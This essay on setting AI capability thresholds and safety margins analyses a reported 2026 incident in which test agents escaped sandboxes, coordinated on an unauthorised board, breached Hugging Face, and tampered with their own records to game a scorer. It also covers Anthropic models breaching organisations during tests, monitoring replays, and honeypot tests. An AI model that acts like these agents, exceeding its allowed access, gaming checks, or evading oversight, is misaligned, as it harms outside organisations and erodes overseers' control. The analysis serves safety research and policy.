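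The tests launched tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI intended to keep apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its production systems and took a limited amount of internal data. Others refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

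In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, METR concluded that they had mostly been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

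Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. The remedy depends on why the agents acted as they did. Hiding the answers more carefully might stop agents that set out to steal them, but would do little about agents that won't give up on a task that has no solution.

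The incident is hard to classify in the table. The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so under the Critical threshold it was a near miss by models that OpenAI had not placed at that level. At least one of the models was above the High threshold, but the safeguards OpenAI uses for released models were off.

### Warnings before the attack

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a weakness sooner. OpenAI had several in the weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

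In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

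Hindsight makes such warnings look more obvious than they were. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts were not followed by a breach. If only one of 100 such alerts had preceded a breach, letting the test continue would have been right 99 times, though it might still have been wrong on balance if that one breach did enough harm. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents in this kind of test had taken over part of its own infrastructure, although the leaders handling the incident did not yet understand the importance of the message board.

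OpenAI also had a near miss. The day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it reported pausing another pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox, according to KQED.

### What goes unreported

A threshold can look better than it is because incidents never reach the public. Hugging Face detected this attack itself and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and concerned activity on its own network. OpenAI linked the two events the next day. If the agents had attacked a company that didn't notice, the connection might have taken much longer to emerge.

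Reporting rules may also leave gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. A count of incidents involving released models would leave it out too.

Companies that invite outside investigators risk being embarrassed by the findings. METR acknowledges that it had this in mind when it negotiated edits and redactions with OpenAI. It worried that its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and says the worry influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

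### Which part failed

The incident is a reason to doubt OpenAI's judgement of what the models could do. The technical report describes agents that found unknown flaws and attacked "hardened production environments" without human direction. This is close to the wording of the Critical threshold, although the threshold refers to "many" systems and the agents attacked those of one company. OpenAI nevertheless calls Astra the first model it has placed at Critical.

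One explanation is that the agents could do more together than alone. METR found that they reached milestones they could not have reached separately, partly because some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. A test that scores each agent separately would miss this. OpenAI's later assessments of Astra allowed it up to 64 helpers, which is closer to the conditions of the attack but still far fewer than 700.

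The test result also came too late to guide the precautions for the test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how capable the research model was and what safeguards it would need. A developer has to choose the precautions for such a test from a forecast of the model's capabilities, and OpenAI's forecast was too low. Monitoring was not running because the company had underestimated the model, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in The Next Web.

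The lack of monitoring is the clearest failure. Testers have a good reason to turn off refusals, but they can keep monitoring on without interfering with the measurement, because it can watch the model and alert staff without blocking the model's answers. Monitoring mainly requires computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of the amount used to run the models it monitors. Before July, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly training its most capable models and employees' use of them.

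OpenAI's 2025 framework also left a gap in its safeguards for the research model. Its safeguards for wide in-house use did not apply because only a few employees used the model, and its full safeguards for development began only at Critical. The incident therefore suggests that the threshold for monitoring models in development was too high, even if the release threshold was right. OpenAI has since lowered the monitoring threshold in practice through its monitoring rule for models at least as capable as Sol.

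A lower threshold would still be based on capability, which explains only part of what happened. The research model was about the same scale as Sol but did much more of the damage. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems and to contact other agents without permission became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. The model's training had sometimes rewarded cheating of this kind. Two models with the same score on a cyber test could therefore differ greatly in propensity, or how readily they take harmful actions they are capable of.

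The same model can also behave very differently depending on its setting. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT made attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, even though the models were no less able to do it. A rule based only on capability would apply equally to both settings, although the risk in one is a small fraction of that in the other.

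Much of the evidence about what failed comes from OpenAI. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and mostly studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned remedies. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. The agents under investigation had tried to tamper with their own records, and succeeded in small ways in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

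According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover more, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, whether particular training runs caused it, and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

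### A test with forbidden targets

OpenAI turned the incident into a test of behaviour by adding "honeypots" to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. These are forbidden decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reports that Sol, without production safeguards, attacked them in 56 percent of the simulated cases. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

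Astra behaved much better than Sol on this test, but it is also much better at cyberattacks, so it counts as more dangerous under a capability threshold. A developer that used only the honeypots might conclude that Astra needed fewer safeguards. That would be a mistake if criminals could get Astra to help them, because their intentions would then matter more than the model's own tendencies.

Astra's perfect record is also hard to interpret without the number of tests. If OpenAI ran 100, the rule of three would give a 95 percent confidence upper limit of 3 percent on the true failure rate, or 300 agents out of 10,000. Much lower rates can matter too, because a single agent started the main message board in July. If 1 agent in 10,000 were willing to do this, a run of 10,000 would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

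OpenAI had studied the incident and changed its training before it reported Astra's result. Astra's good behaviour on the honeypots could mean that it has learned to respect limits in general, or only in situations like that incident. It might also have recognised some of the honeypots, since Apollo Research found that Astra often mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested.

The attack also involved pressure from other agents. One agent stopped because it doubted it had permission, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's description of the honeypot test mentions no such pressure, and a model that behaves well alone could behave worse in a group.

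### The October replay

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a layered system in which simple detectors watch a model's internal activity, and other models examine its reasoning and actions before deciding whether to alert a person. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports.

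In The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI says its staff would have had time to intervene. That is plausible, but the replay tested only the alert, not the response. Staff also received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue. OpenAI has since set a 30-minute deadline for pausing flagged activity, which makes a repeat less likely.

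Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the replay, notes that the company ran the replay itself and that no independent validation has appeared. Outsiders would also want to know how often the system raises false alarms. A monitor that alerted staff every half hour, regardless of what the agents were doing, would pass the replay, but staff would soon learn to ignore it.

Even an accurate, independently checked replay would cover only one incident. Suppose agents could cause the next one in 20 equally likely ways, including the way they caused the last one, in July. One monitor detects only the July behaviour, and another detects 19 of the 20, including July's. Both pass the replay, but the first has a 5 percent chance of catching the next incident and the second has a 95 percent chance.

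Engineers who know how an incident unfolded will look for its particular signs. When OpenAI searched its past records, it used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the new system includes those improvements, the replay partly tests it on material the engineers had already studied. The next incident might instead involve a single patient agent that sends no messages, or one whose written reasoning conceals what it is doing.

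Agents may also change their behaviour because of the monitoring. The agents in the recording couldn't react to monitors that didn't exist yet, but they did try to alter the evidence they expected the scorer to check. A future agent that knew about the new monitors might try something similar, and replaying the old recording can't show whether it would succeed.

A new incident is a better test than an old one. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. This is evidence that the monitoring system can catch an escape as it happens, but it is only one success, and the record would not include escapes that the monitors missed.

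OpenAI looks for missed cases by sending the next layer of review a random 5 percent of the activity that its first detectors classify as harmless. If the reviewers found three problems in that sample, the detectors would probably have missed about 60 in total. This method finds only problems that the reviewing models can recognise, so a completely new kind of misbehaviour might get past both layers. OpenAI also uses simulated attacks and red teaming, which can test the monitors on failures that have not happened yet.

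### Anthropic's breaches and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations. The breaches happened during evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly, and the earliest was in April. Because several models were involved, the faulty setup is a more likely common cause than a sudden jump in one model's ability. As at OpenAI, the damage happened during testing, so a threshold that only controlled release would not have prevented it. The gap between April and the disclosure also shows that a few months without reports may only mean that incidents have not been reported yet.

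In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Less than a month earlier, the company had reported that the first Astra never pursued the forbidden targets. The two results may come from different tests, but they show why a developer can't assume that one version's good behaviour will carry over to the next.

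A capability threshold would not have detected this problem, since GPT-6.1 Astra could have had the same abilities as its predecessor and still been less safe to release. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can act on a model's behaviour without a formal threshold. But the 2025 framework defines its levels by capability, so it gives outsiders no figure for how often a model may exceed its authority before OpenAI has to withhold it.

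## How far below the danger point to set the limit

A developer can estimate the danger point only roughly from tests and incidents, so it has to set the capability threshold some distance below its best estimate. It can calculate this safety margin from the risk it will tolerate, the shape of the curve and how well it knows where the curve rises. The calculations here are illustrative and use arbitrary units of capability, and real curves may have other shapes.

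### A curve in a known place

Suppose the probability of serious harm follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c)))

Here x is the model's capability, c is the danger point, where harm has a 50 percent probability, and k is the steepness. Setting the probability equal to a tolerance r and solving for x gives:

threshold = c − ln((1 − r)/r) / k

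For a tolerance of 1 percent, the logarithm is about 4.6, so the margin is about 4.6 units when k is 1 and 0.46 when k is 10.

The formula gives the steeper curve the smaller margin, but it assumes that the developer knows exactly where the danger point is. If the danger point is one unit lower than the developer thinks, the probability of harm at the threshold is 2.7 percent on the gentle curve and 99.6 percent on the steep one.

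### A step in an unknown place

Now suppose the curve is a step, with no chance of harm below it and certain harm above it. The developer doesn't know where the step is. Its beliefs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on its best estimate, m, with standard deviation s. A release then causes harm only if the step lies below the model's capability, so:

threshold = m − 2.33s for a tolerance of 1 percent, or m − 1.64s for 5 percent

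Steepness no longer appears in the formula. If the best estimate is 100 and s is 4, the threshold for a 1 percent tolerance is 90.7. If better evidence halves s, the margin also halves, and the threshold rises to 95.3.

A developer can therefore justify a smaller margin by validating the threshold. Trials with novices, tests on defended networks and studies of incidents could all reduce s, but they might also show that the danger point is lower than expected. If s fell to 2 and the best estimate of the danger point fell to 94, the threshold would drop to 89.3 despite the smaller margin.

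Real curves are not perfectly sharp, and their location is uncertain. When the uncertainty in location, s, is large, the curve's steepness, k, has little effect on the margin. With s at 4 and a 1 percent tolerance, the margin is roughly 10 units for a logistic curve with k at 1, and 9.3 for one with k at 10.

### Errors in the test itself

Structural engineers use almost the same formula. *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors*, course notes from Duke University, compares the reliability index of a design with the gap between its average strength and the average load on it, divided by their combined spread. Engineers calculate the combined spread by adding the squares of the two standard deviations and taking the square root. *Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), defines the index so that each value corresponds to one probability of failure. An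 index of 2.33 corresponds to a 1 percent probability of failure.

For an AI model, the danger point corresponds to strength and the model's capability corresponds to load. A test measures capability with some error, which widens the margin. If s is 4 and the test has a standard deviation of 3, the combined spread is 5 and the margin is 11.6 units. A perfect test would reduce the margin to 9.3. Halving s while keeping the imperfect test would reduce it to 8.4.

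Tests can also consistently underestimate what a model can do. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can elicit everything that internet users will after a release, so developers should set thresholds that allow for this. A developer that expects users to get 2 units more out of a model than its testers did should subtract 2 from the threshold. In the example with a combined spread of 5, this would lower the threshold to 86.4.

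### Fat tails

A fat-tailed distribution gives much more probability to values far from the mean than a normal distribution does, which suits a danger point that could turn out to be far lower than anyone expected. The table compares a normal distribution with a fat-tailed one that has the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). The last column gives the margin that would be enough for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

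| Tolerance | Normal | Fat-tailed | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64s | 1.36s | 4.4s |
| 1% | 2.33s | 2.62s | 9.9s |
| 0.1% | 3.09s | 5.90s | 31.6s |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26s | 27.7s | 316s |

At a tolerance of 5 percent, the fat-tailed distribution needs the smaller margin, because more of its probability is close to the average. At 1 percent, the two margins are similar. At 1 in 100,000, the fat-tailed margin is more than six times as large. Nobody has enough evidence about AI to tell which distribution is right, so a developer that claims such a strict tolerance is mostly relying on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

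The harm scenario itself could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that attackers have an easier route that nobody considered, and that much weaker models are good enough for it. A threshold near the original estimate would then carry a risk of about 2 percent. Adding another s or two to the margin could not bring the risk down to 1 percent, but searching for the missing route might.

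### How far apart to put the alert and the limit

A developer can overshoot even a well-placed threshold if the model improves a lot between two tests. If a model can gain up to J units before the next test, the alert threshold must be at least J below the capability threshold. For example, if the capability threshold is 86.4 and the model can gain up to 5, the alert threshold must be 81.4 or lower. A model that scores just under the alert threshold can then reach the capability threshold by the next test but not pass it.

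J should be the largest plausible gain, because if it were the average gain, the model would overshoot the limit about half the time. It should also include any gain made while the lab responds. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google DeepMind's internal councils review and approve the response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. If the model gained 2 more units while they deliberated, the alert would have to be 7 units below the limit.

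A developer can avoid the extra gain by pausing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was delaying its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

Early policies linked tests to computing power. OpenAI's first framework required dangerous-capability tests at least once per doubling of effective training compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to Anthropic's approach at the time. It noted that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute, so something else might change the risk within a threefold increase or less.

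A developer that tests at every doubling of compute will run at least one test during any threefold increase, but one that tests at every fourfold increase might run none. A test partway through a sudden change in ability helps only if the alert threshold is low enough to trigger at that point, and a doubling of compute does not correspond to a fixed increase in a dangerous ability.

METR found that policies typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. These schedules don't by themselves limit how much a model can gain between tests. The top score among Anthropic's models on its capability index rose 4.5 points between September and November 2026, so an alert would have needed to be at least that far below the limit. If Anthropic had tested only the models it released, the gap would have had to be 6.9 points.

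For a single attack, J can cover nearly the whole scale, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the UK's Zero Energy simulation. An alert based on reliability per step would trigger earlier than one based on the success rate. In the 32-step attack, an alert set at 90 percent per step would trigger when the model finished only 3 percent of its attempts.

### Stricter targets for sudden failure

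Engineers have long required larger margins where failure would come without warning. ASCE, the American Society of Civil Engineers, publishes ASCE 7, a standard for the loads a structure must withstand, which building codes in the United States and elsewhere adopt. Its reliability targets depend on how a structure would fail. For ordinary buildings and loads other than earthquakes, tsunamis and extraordinary events, they are:

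| Kind of failure | Target annual probability | Reliability index over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Not sudden, and damage does not spread widely | 3 in 100,000 | 3.0 |
| Either sudden or widely spreading | 5 in 1 million | 3.5 |
| Both sudden and widely spreading | 7 in 10 million | 4.0 |

The target for the worst kind of failure is about 43 times stricter than for the mildest, but the index rises only from 3 to 4. In the AI example with s at 4, that would raise the margin from 12 to 16 units. This increase is modest because the calculation assumes a normal distribution, and fat tails would make it much larger.

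In ASCE's standard, "local" describes damage that stays in one part of a building. A local failure of an AI model occurs on a small set of inputs, but the damage could be widespread if attackers everywhere used the same jailbreak. A developer who borrowed ASCE's targets would have to classify that failure as sudden and spreading.

Engineers must also work out which kind of failure a design would have. *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (2025) argues that ASCE 7 provides no way to assess this once failure occurs, because its risk categories reflect a building's importance. The paper recommends checking first how likely a design is to fail, and then how severe the failure would be.

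The estimated safety of a limit can depend heavily on the kind of failure assumed. In *Realizing the Creep and Damage Effect on Masonry Panel Design*, the same brick panel has a reliability index of 8.0 if it deforms before breaking and 4.1 if it is brittle. The paper warns that designing on the more favourable assumption is too risky. Under an intermediate assumption, the index falls from 4.5 to 3.3 after 360 days of constant load, which makes failure about 140 times as likely. An AI threshold can similarly become unsafe after release, as users find better ways to draw out the model's capabilities.

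The American concrete code, ACI 318, requires a larger safety margin for members that would fail with little warning. Engineers multiply a member's calculated strength by 0.90 if its steel would stretch visibly before the member broke, and usually by 0.65 if its concrete would crush first. To carry a load of 100 tonnes, the ductile member therefore needs a calculated strength of 111 tonnes, and the brittle one needs 154. The factor is lower for brittle members partly because they give less warning, but also because they are more sensitive to weak concrete and often hold up more of the building.

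The International Atomic Energy Agency's design rules for nuclear plants define a "cliff-edge effect" as an abrupt shift to severely abnormal plant behaviour after a small deviation in one condition. For instance, floodwater just below the door of a generator room does no harm, but a few more centimetres could cut off the plant's emergency power. The rules require enough margin to avoid such effects, so designers must work out how much worse than expected a flood would have to be to reach the door.

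### What engineers know and AI developers don't

These precedents support larger margins for abrupt failure, but their numbers don't apply to AI. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* describes how researchers set the snow loads in the 2022 edition of ASCE 7. They fitted a distribution to snow measurements, ran simulations to find the load that met the reliability target, and assessed the results at nearly 8,000 locations. Nobody has measured the danger point for any AI model, because that would mean observing the harm.

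Rare disasters are a closer comparison, because engineers also have little direct experience of them. Chock (2017), in *Tsunami Design Target Reliabilities*, estimated how often columns would fail in tsunamis by repeatedly drawing values for water depth, debris, concrete strength and other factors. A column counted as failing whenever the load exceeded its strength. The calculation used at least a million draws, and up to 250 million for evacuation refuges. In a tsunami so large that the chance of a larger one within 50 years is 2 percent, an outer column would have about a 7.5 percent chance of failing in an ordinary building and a chance below 1 percent in a refuge.

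Chock could do this because physics links the depth and speed of water to the force on a column, and laboratories can measure how much force concrete withstands before it breaks. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks use the same kind of simulation, but their probability distributions come from expert opinion. Drawing more samples from those distributions reduces random error in the results but doesn't correct mistakes in the experts' estimates.

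According to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, engineers also know relatively little about how structures actually behave, and high safety factors can give a false impression of absolute safety. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Target Reliability* excludes failures caused by "human error or ignorance" from its targets. Both are central to AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other organisations during tests that people had contained badly, and s is itself a measure of ignorance.

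Under one of the committee's rules, a structure with several equally important ways to fail needs a higher level of reliability. Developers can apply this rule to AI without any failure data. If a model has five independent routes to harm and each has a 1 percent chance of being past its danger point, the chance that at least one is past it is 4.9 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, the developer can allow only 0.2 percent for each route, which increases the margin from 2.33s to 2.88s.

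### Warning signs before a jump

A smaller margin might be enough if there were some warning as a model approached the step. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, examines a mathematical version of this problem. A quantity α varies at random. It might represent computing power, autonomy or the strength of attacks, but Perrier doesn't specify which. Below a critical value, α*, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the system moves to a different state, and the loss depends on how far that state is from the safe one.

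Perrier's theorem connects large losses to crossings of the critical value:

probability that the loss exceeds y = probability that α is at least α* + η(y)

The offset η(y) is supposed to shrink to zero as y grows. If it does, the chance of an enormous loss would be almost the same as the chance of crossing at all, so a developer could control the chance of such a loss by controlling the chance of crossing.

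The theorem holds only in the extreme case where every crossing causes an unlimited loss. As y grows, fewer outcomes exceed it, so the left side cannot rise. The offset also shrinks, which lets more values of α count, so the right side cannot fall. Over the range of values α can take, both conditions can hold only if the offset is zero for all large y, which is the case of unlimited loss.

Perrier's worked example behaves differently. It uses a "fold" from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change state suddenly. Past the critical value, the new state grows with the square root of the overshoot. If the loss is the square of the state, a loss ten times as large requires an overshoot ten times as large. The offset therefore grows with y, and crossing the threshold slightly does almost no damage, so the example doesn't show a sudden jump in loss there.

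The chance that α crosses its critical value is still an upper limit on the chance of any loss, because in the model losses occur only if it crosses. If α follows a normal distribution, keeping its average 2.33 standard deviations below the critical value limits the chance of a crossing to 1 percent. The formula is the same as for a hidden step, but the spread now comes from changing conditions, such as better tools or more determined attackers.

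In this model, losses are zero everywhere below the critical value, so a developer could not use them to anticipate a crossing and would have to watch α itself. Perrier recommends this, but the paper contains no data and does not identify a quantity to watch in a real system.

Some physical and ecological systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a fold, and this slowing is a warning sign. Near a simple fold, the speed of recovery is proportional to the square root of the distance to the fold, so it halves when the distance falls to a quarter of its earlier value. It is unclear what recovery would mean for a language model's capabilities, which change from one version to the next during training. Partial progress on the dangerous task is a more plausible warning sign, although it would not reveal a sudden change that depends on attackers or defences outside the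 model.

### The cost of a wide margin

A wide margin will usually restrict models that are safe. If the best estimate is 100 and s is 4, a model at 95 is well above the 90.7 threshold, but the chance that the step lies below 95 is only about 11 percent. If a developer held back many such models, about nine in ten of them would have been safe.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs of the two mistakes. In the earlier example of safeguards that cost $100 million, the developer should act when the chance of danger exceeds 2 percent (a margin of 8.2 units) if the expected damage is $5 billion, or 20 percent (a margin of 3.4 units) if it is $500 million. The objection is therefore strong for moderate harms and weaker for catastrophic ones. It is also weaker when crossing the threshold means adding safeguards, since many people can still use the model.

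Structural engineers consider cost when they set safety targets. The JCSS targets range from a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 1,000, where failure matters little and safety is expensive, to 1 in a million, where failure is serious and safety is cheap. JCSS also recommends a less strict target when the uncertainty is very large, as with many earthquakes, because high reliability would cost too much.

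Applied to AI, that advice would favour small margins where developers know least. But for extreme consequences, the same guidance recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure shouldn't be built at all. AI developers may also be able to reduce their uncertainty through research, whereas engineers can't make next year's earthquake much more predictable.

### Competitors with smaller margins

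Competition is harder to deal with. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use "safety tax" to mean the performance or other benefits a developer gives up to make a system safe. The higher the tax, the greater the incentive to avoid it. Their extreme example is building only AI as weak as that of 2010. This would avoid catastrophe, but many developers would refuse to give up the benefits of more capable AI.

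Competing developers who all use the same margin still create more risk together than any one of them does alone. If five developers estimate the same danger point with independent errors and each leaves a margin of 2.33s, each has a 1 percent chance of setting its threshold too high, and the chance that at least one does is 4.9 percent. The developer with the highest estimate determines how dangerous the released models can be. If the developers shared their evidence and agreed on one estimate, they could avoid this problem and probably reduce s as well.

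A builder who follows ASCE 7 doesn't usually lose business to one who ignores it, because building codes bind both. AI developers have no equivalent rule on margins. The European code requires a margin but doesn't set its size, and OpenAI's policy lets the company relax its safeguards after a competitor's release. A developer acting alone can prevent harm during its own training, but not harm that users could cause just as easily with a competitor's model. The same was true of Anthropic's old pause pledge.

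### Safety cases

A developer could make a safety case for each model, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes, instead of relying on a fixed threshold. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that such a case covers deployment only "in a given context". A capability threshold, by contrast, treats two models with the same score alike, even if one has no internet access and the other can control a power station.

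Clymer and colleagues describe how to build such a case. The developer describes the system and where it will operate, then lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the theft of the model's weights. It justifies its assumptions about the setting and divides the system into smaller parts. It then argues that no part alone is likely to cause one of those outcomes, and finally that interactions between the parts are unlikely to cause one either. The resulting probability of catastrophe over a stated period must be below a limit, for example 0.1 percent.

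The simplest argument in a safety case is inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. To support it, testers choose tasks the model would need to master before it could cause one, then show that it fails them even after training on them. The testers must also be about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies. The argument relies on a capability threshold, so it needs the same margin. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent and s = 4, the margin is 12.4 units under a normal distribution and 23.6 under the fat-tailed one.

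Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer has to argue that its controls would stop the harm or that the model would reliably behave well. A fixed capability threshold can't settle either question. If the argument combines several safeguards, their failures may not be independent, which is also a problem with separately written programs. In Dung and Mai's example, ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time all fail in 1 in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and in 10 percent of cases if they always fail together.

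Dung and Mai checked seven methods of making AI behave safely against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the methods share weaknesses. One of the conditions is a sudden or extreme gain in capability, since a method may work up to a certain level and fail beyond it. A safety case written for one model might therefore not hold for a slightly stronger successor with the same safeguards.

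A safety case also gives the developer more leeway than a fixed limit. The developer writes it after seeing the model, often with a release date approaching, and can choose which evidence to stress. Clymer and colleagues recommend that evaluators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. They want auditors to keep checking the safety case after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it.

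They also recommend turning parts of the process into hard standards where possible, because these are more objective than an evaluator's judgement. A threshold can serve as such a standard by determining when a developer must produce a safety case, as Google DeepMind's critical levels already do. It still needs a margin, because if it is too close to the danger point, a dangerous model could be released before anyone has to argue that it is safe.

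## Limiting where and to whom a system is released

A wider safety margin does little about a local failure. The invoice reader that fails on mixed currencies scored 99.5 percent overall, so a developer with a pass mark of 99 percent would sell it to everyone, including the freight firm. If the developer required it to pass on every kind of invoice, it couldn't be sold to anyone, even a shop that bills only in euros. The developer could avoid both mistakes by selling it only for single-currency invoices.

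A dangerous ability can be just as narrow. A model that can break into a web browser may also be good at drafting contracts, so a single yes-or-no threshold for release would either keep it from lawyers or make it available to criminals. The level of risk people accept also depends on the setting. The National Academies point out that the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in military use.

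Developers can limit the conditions under which a system is used, who can use it, or how many times it is used in the first weeks after release. They can also have the system switch to a safer fallback when it receives unfamiliar inputs.

### Declared operating ranges

Makers of automated vehicles declare the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, called its operational design domain. A robotaxi might be limited to mapped streets in one city, speeds below 40 miles an hour, and weather without snow. To set these limits, the maker has to know which conditions affect the vehicle's driving and test the vehicle in combinations of them, such as rain at night. The vehicle must also detect when it is about to go outside the limits and be able to stop safely.

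The National Academies describe ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers accidents in which nothing has broken. In these accidents, the system works as designed but encounters a situation it can't handle, or someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. A language model's failure on one kind of request is similar, since there is no faulty part to find.

For an AI agent, a range is easiest to enforce when it limits what the agent can access. A developer can block network access or withhold permission to make payments without knowing which prompts would make the agent misbehave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Such a limit protects outsiders only while the isolation holds, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from their sandbox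 in July.

A range defined by subject is much harder to enforce. A camera can detect snow, and a few lines of code can find two currency symbols on an invoice, but no simple check can determine whether a question about software is part of an attack.

### Access by type of user

To limit access by type of user, a developer must know who is asking and what they are likely to do with the answer. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security workers more help than the public gets. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research. The company checks users' identities, monitors use, restricts what users may do and requires legal statements from them.

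OpenAI tested the tiers on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Daybreak Red model built on Sol, completed 95.0 percent. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* could not verify the figures. If they are right, removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because Sol still refused them. A developer that wants tiers that differ this much may need to train a separate model for each.

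*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes tiers for whole systems, with independent bodies deciding who may use each one. Anyone could use learning systems, identified users could use more capable ones for research, and only vetted organisations could use the most advanced. Assessors would look at a system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. They would assign the highest tier that any of these indicated.

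This rule prevents a high score on one measure from being averaged away, which suits a narrow danger. But it classifies the whole system, so it would probably put Astra in the top tier even for a lawyer drafting contracts. Daybreak instead gives different users access to different capabilities of a model.

Vetting also establishes who people are better than it predicts what they will do. Suppose a developer approves 10,000 defenders, and 1 in 1,000 is dishonest or loses control of an account. Ten attackers would then have access to nearly everything the developer was trying to restrict. OpenAI lists stolen trusted accounts among the threats it plans for, and from September 2026 it required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys. These keys make accounts harder to steal but don't prevent a dishonest owner from misusing one.

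### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, the developer starts with a small share of use and expands if the results are good. The developer sets a stopping rule in advance, which is the number of failures that would halt the expansion. This requires knowing what failure rate is tolerable and being able to recognise failures quickly.

Suppose a service handles a million uses a day, and a new model fails in 1 of every 100,000. If the developer releases the model to 1 percent of traffic, it gets 10,000 uses a day and fails once every ten days on average. Over 30 days, the developer should expect three failures and has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A full release over the same period would cause about 300 failures.

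If the developer would tolerate a rate of one in a million, it can choose a rule by comparing two kinds of error over the 30 days.

| Rule | Chance of stopping a model that fails 1 in 100,000 times | Chance of stopping a model that fails 1 in a million times |
|---|---|---|
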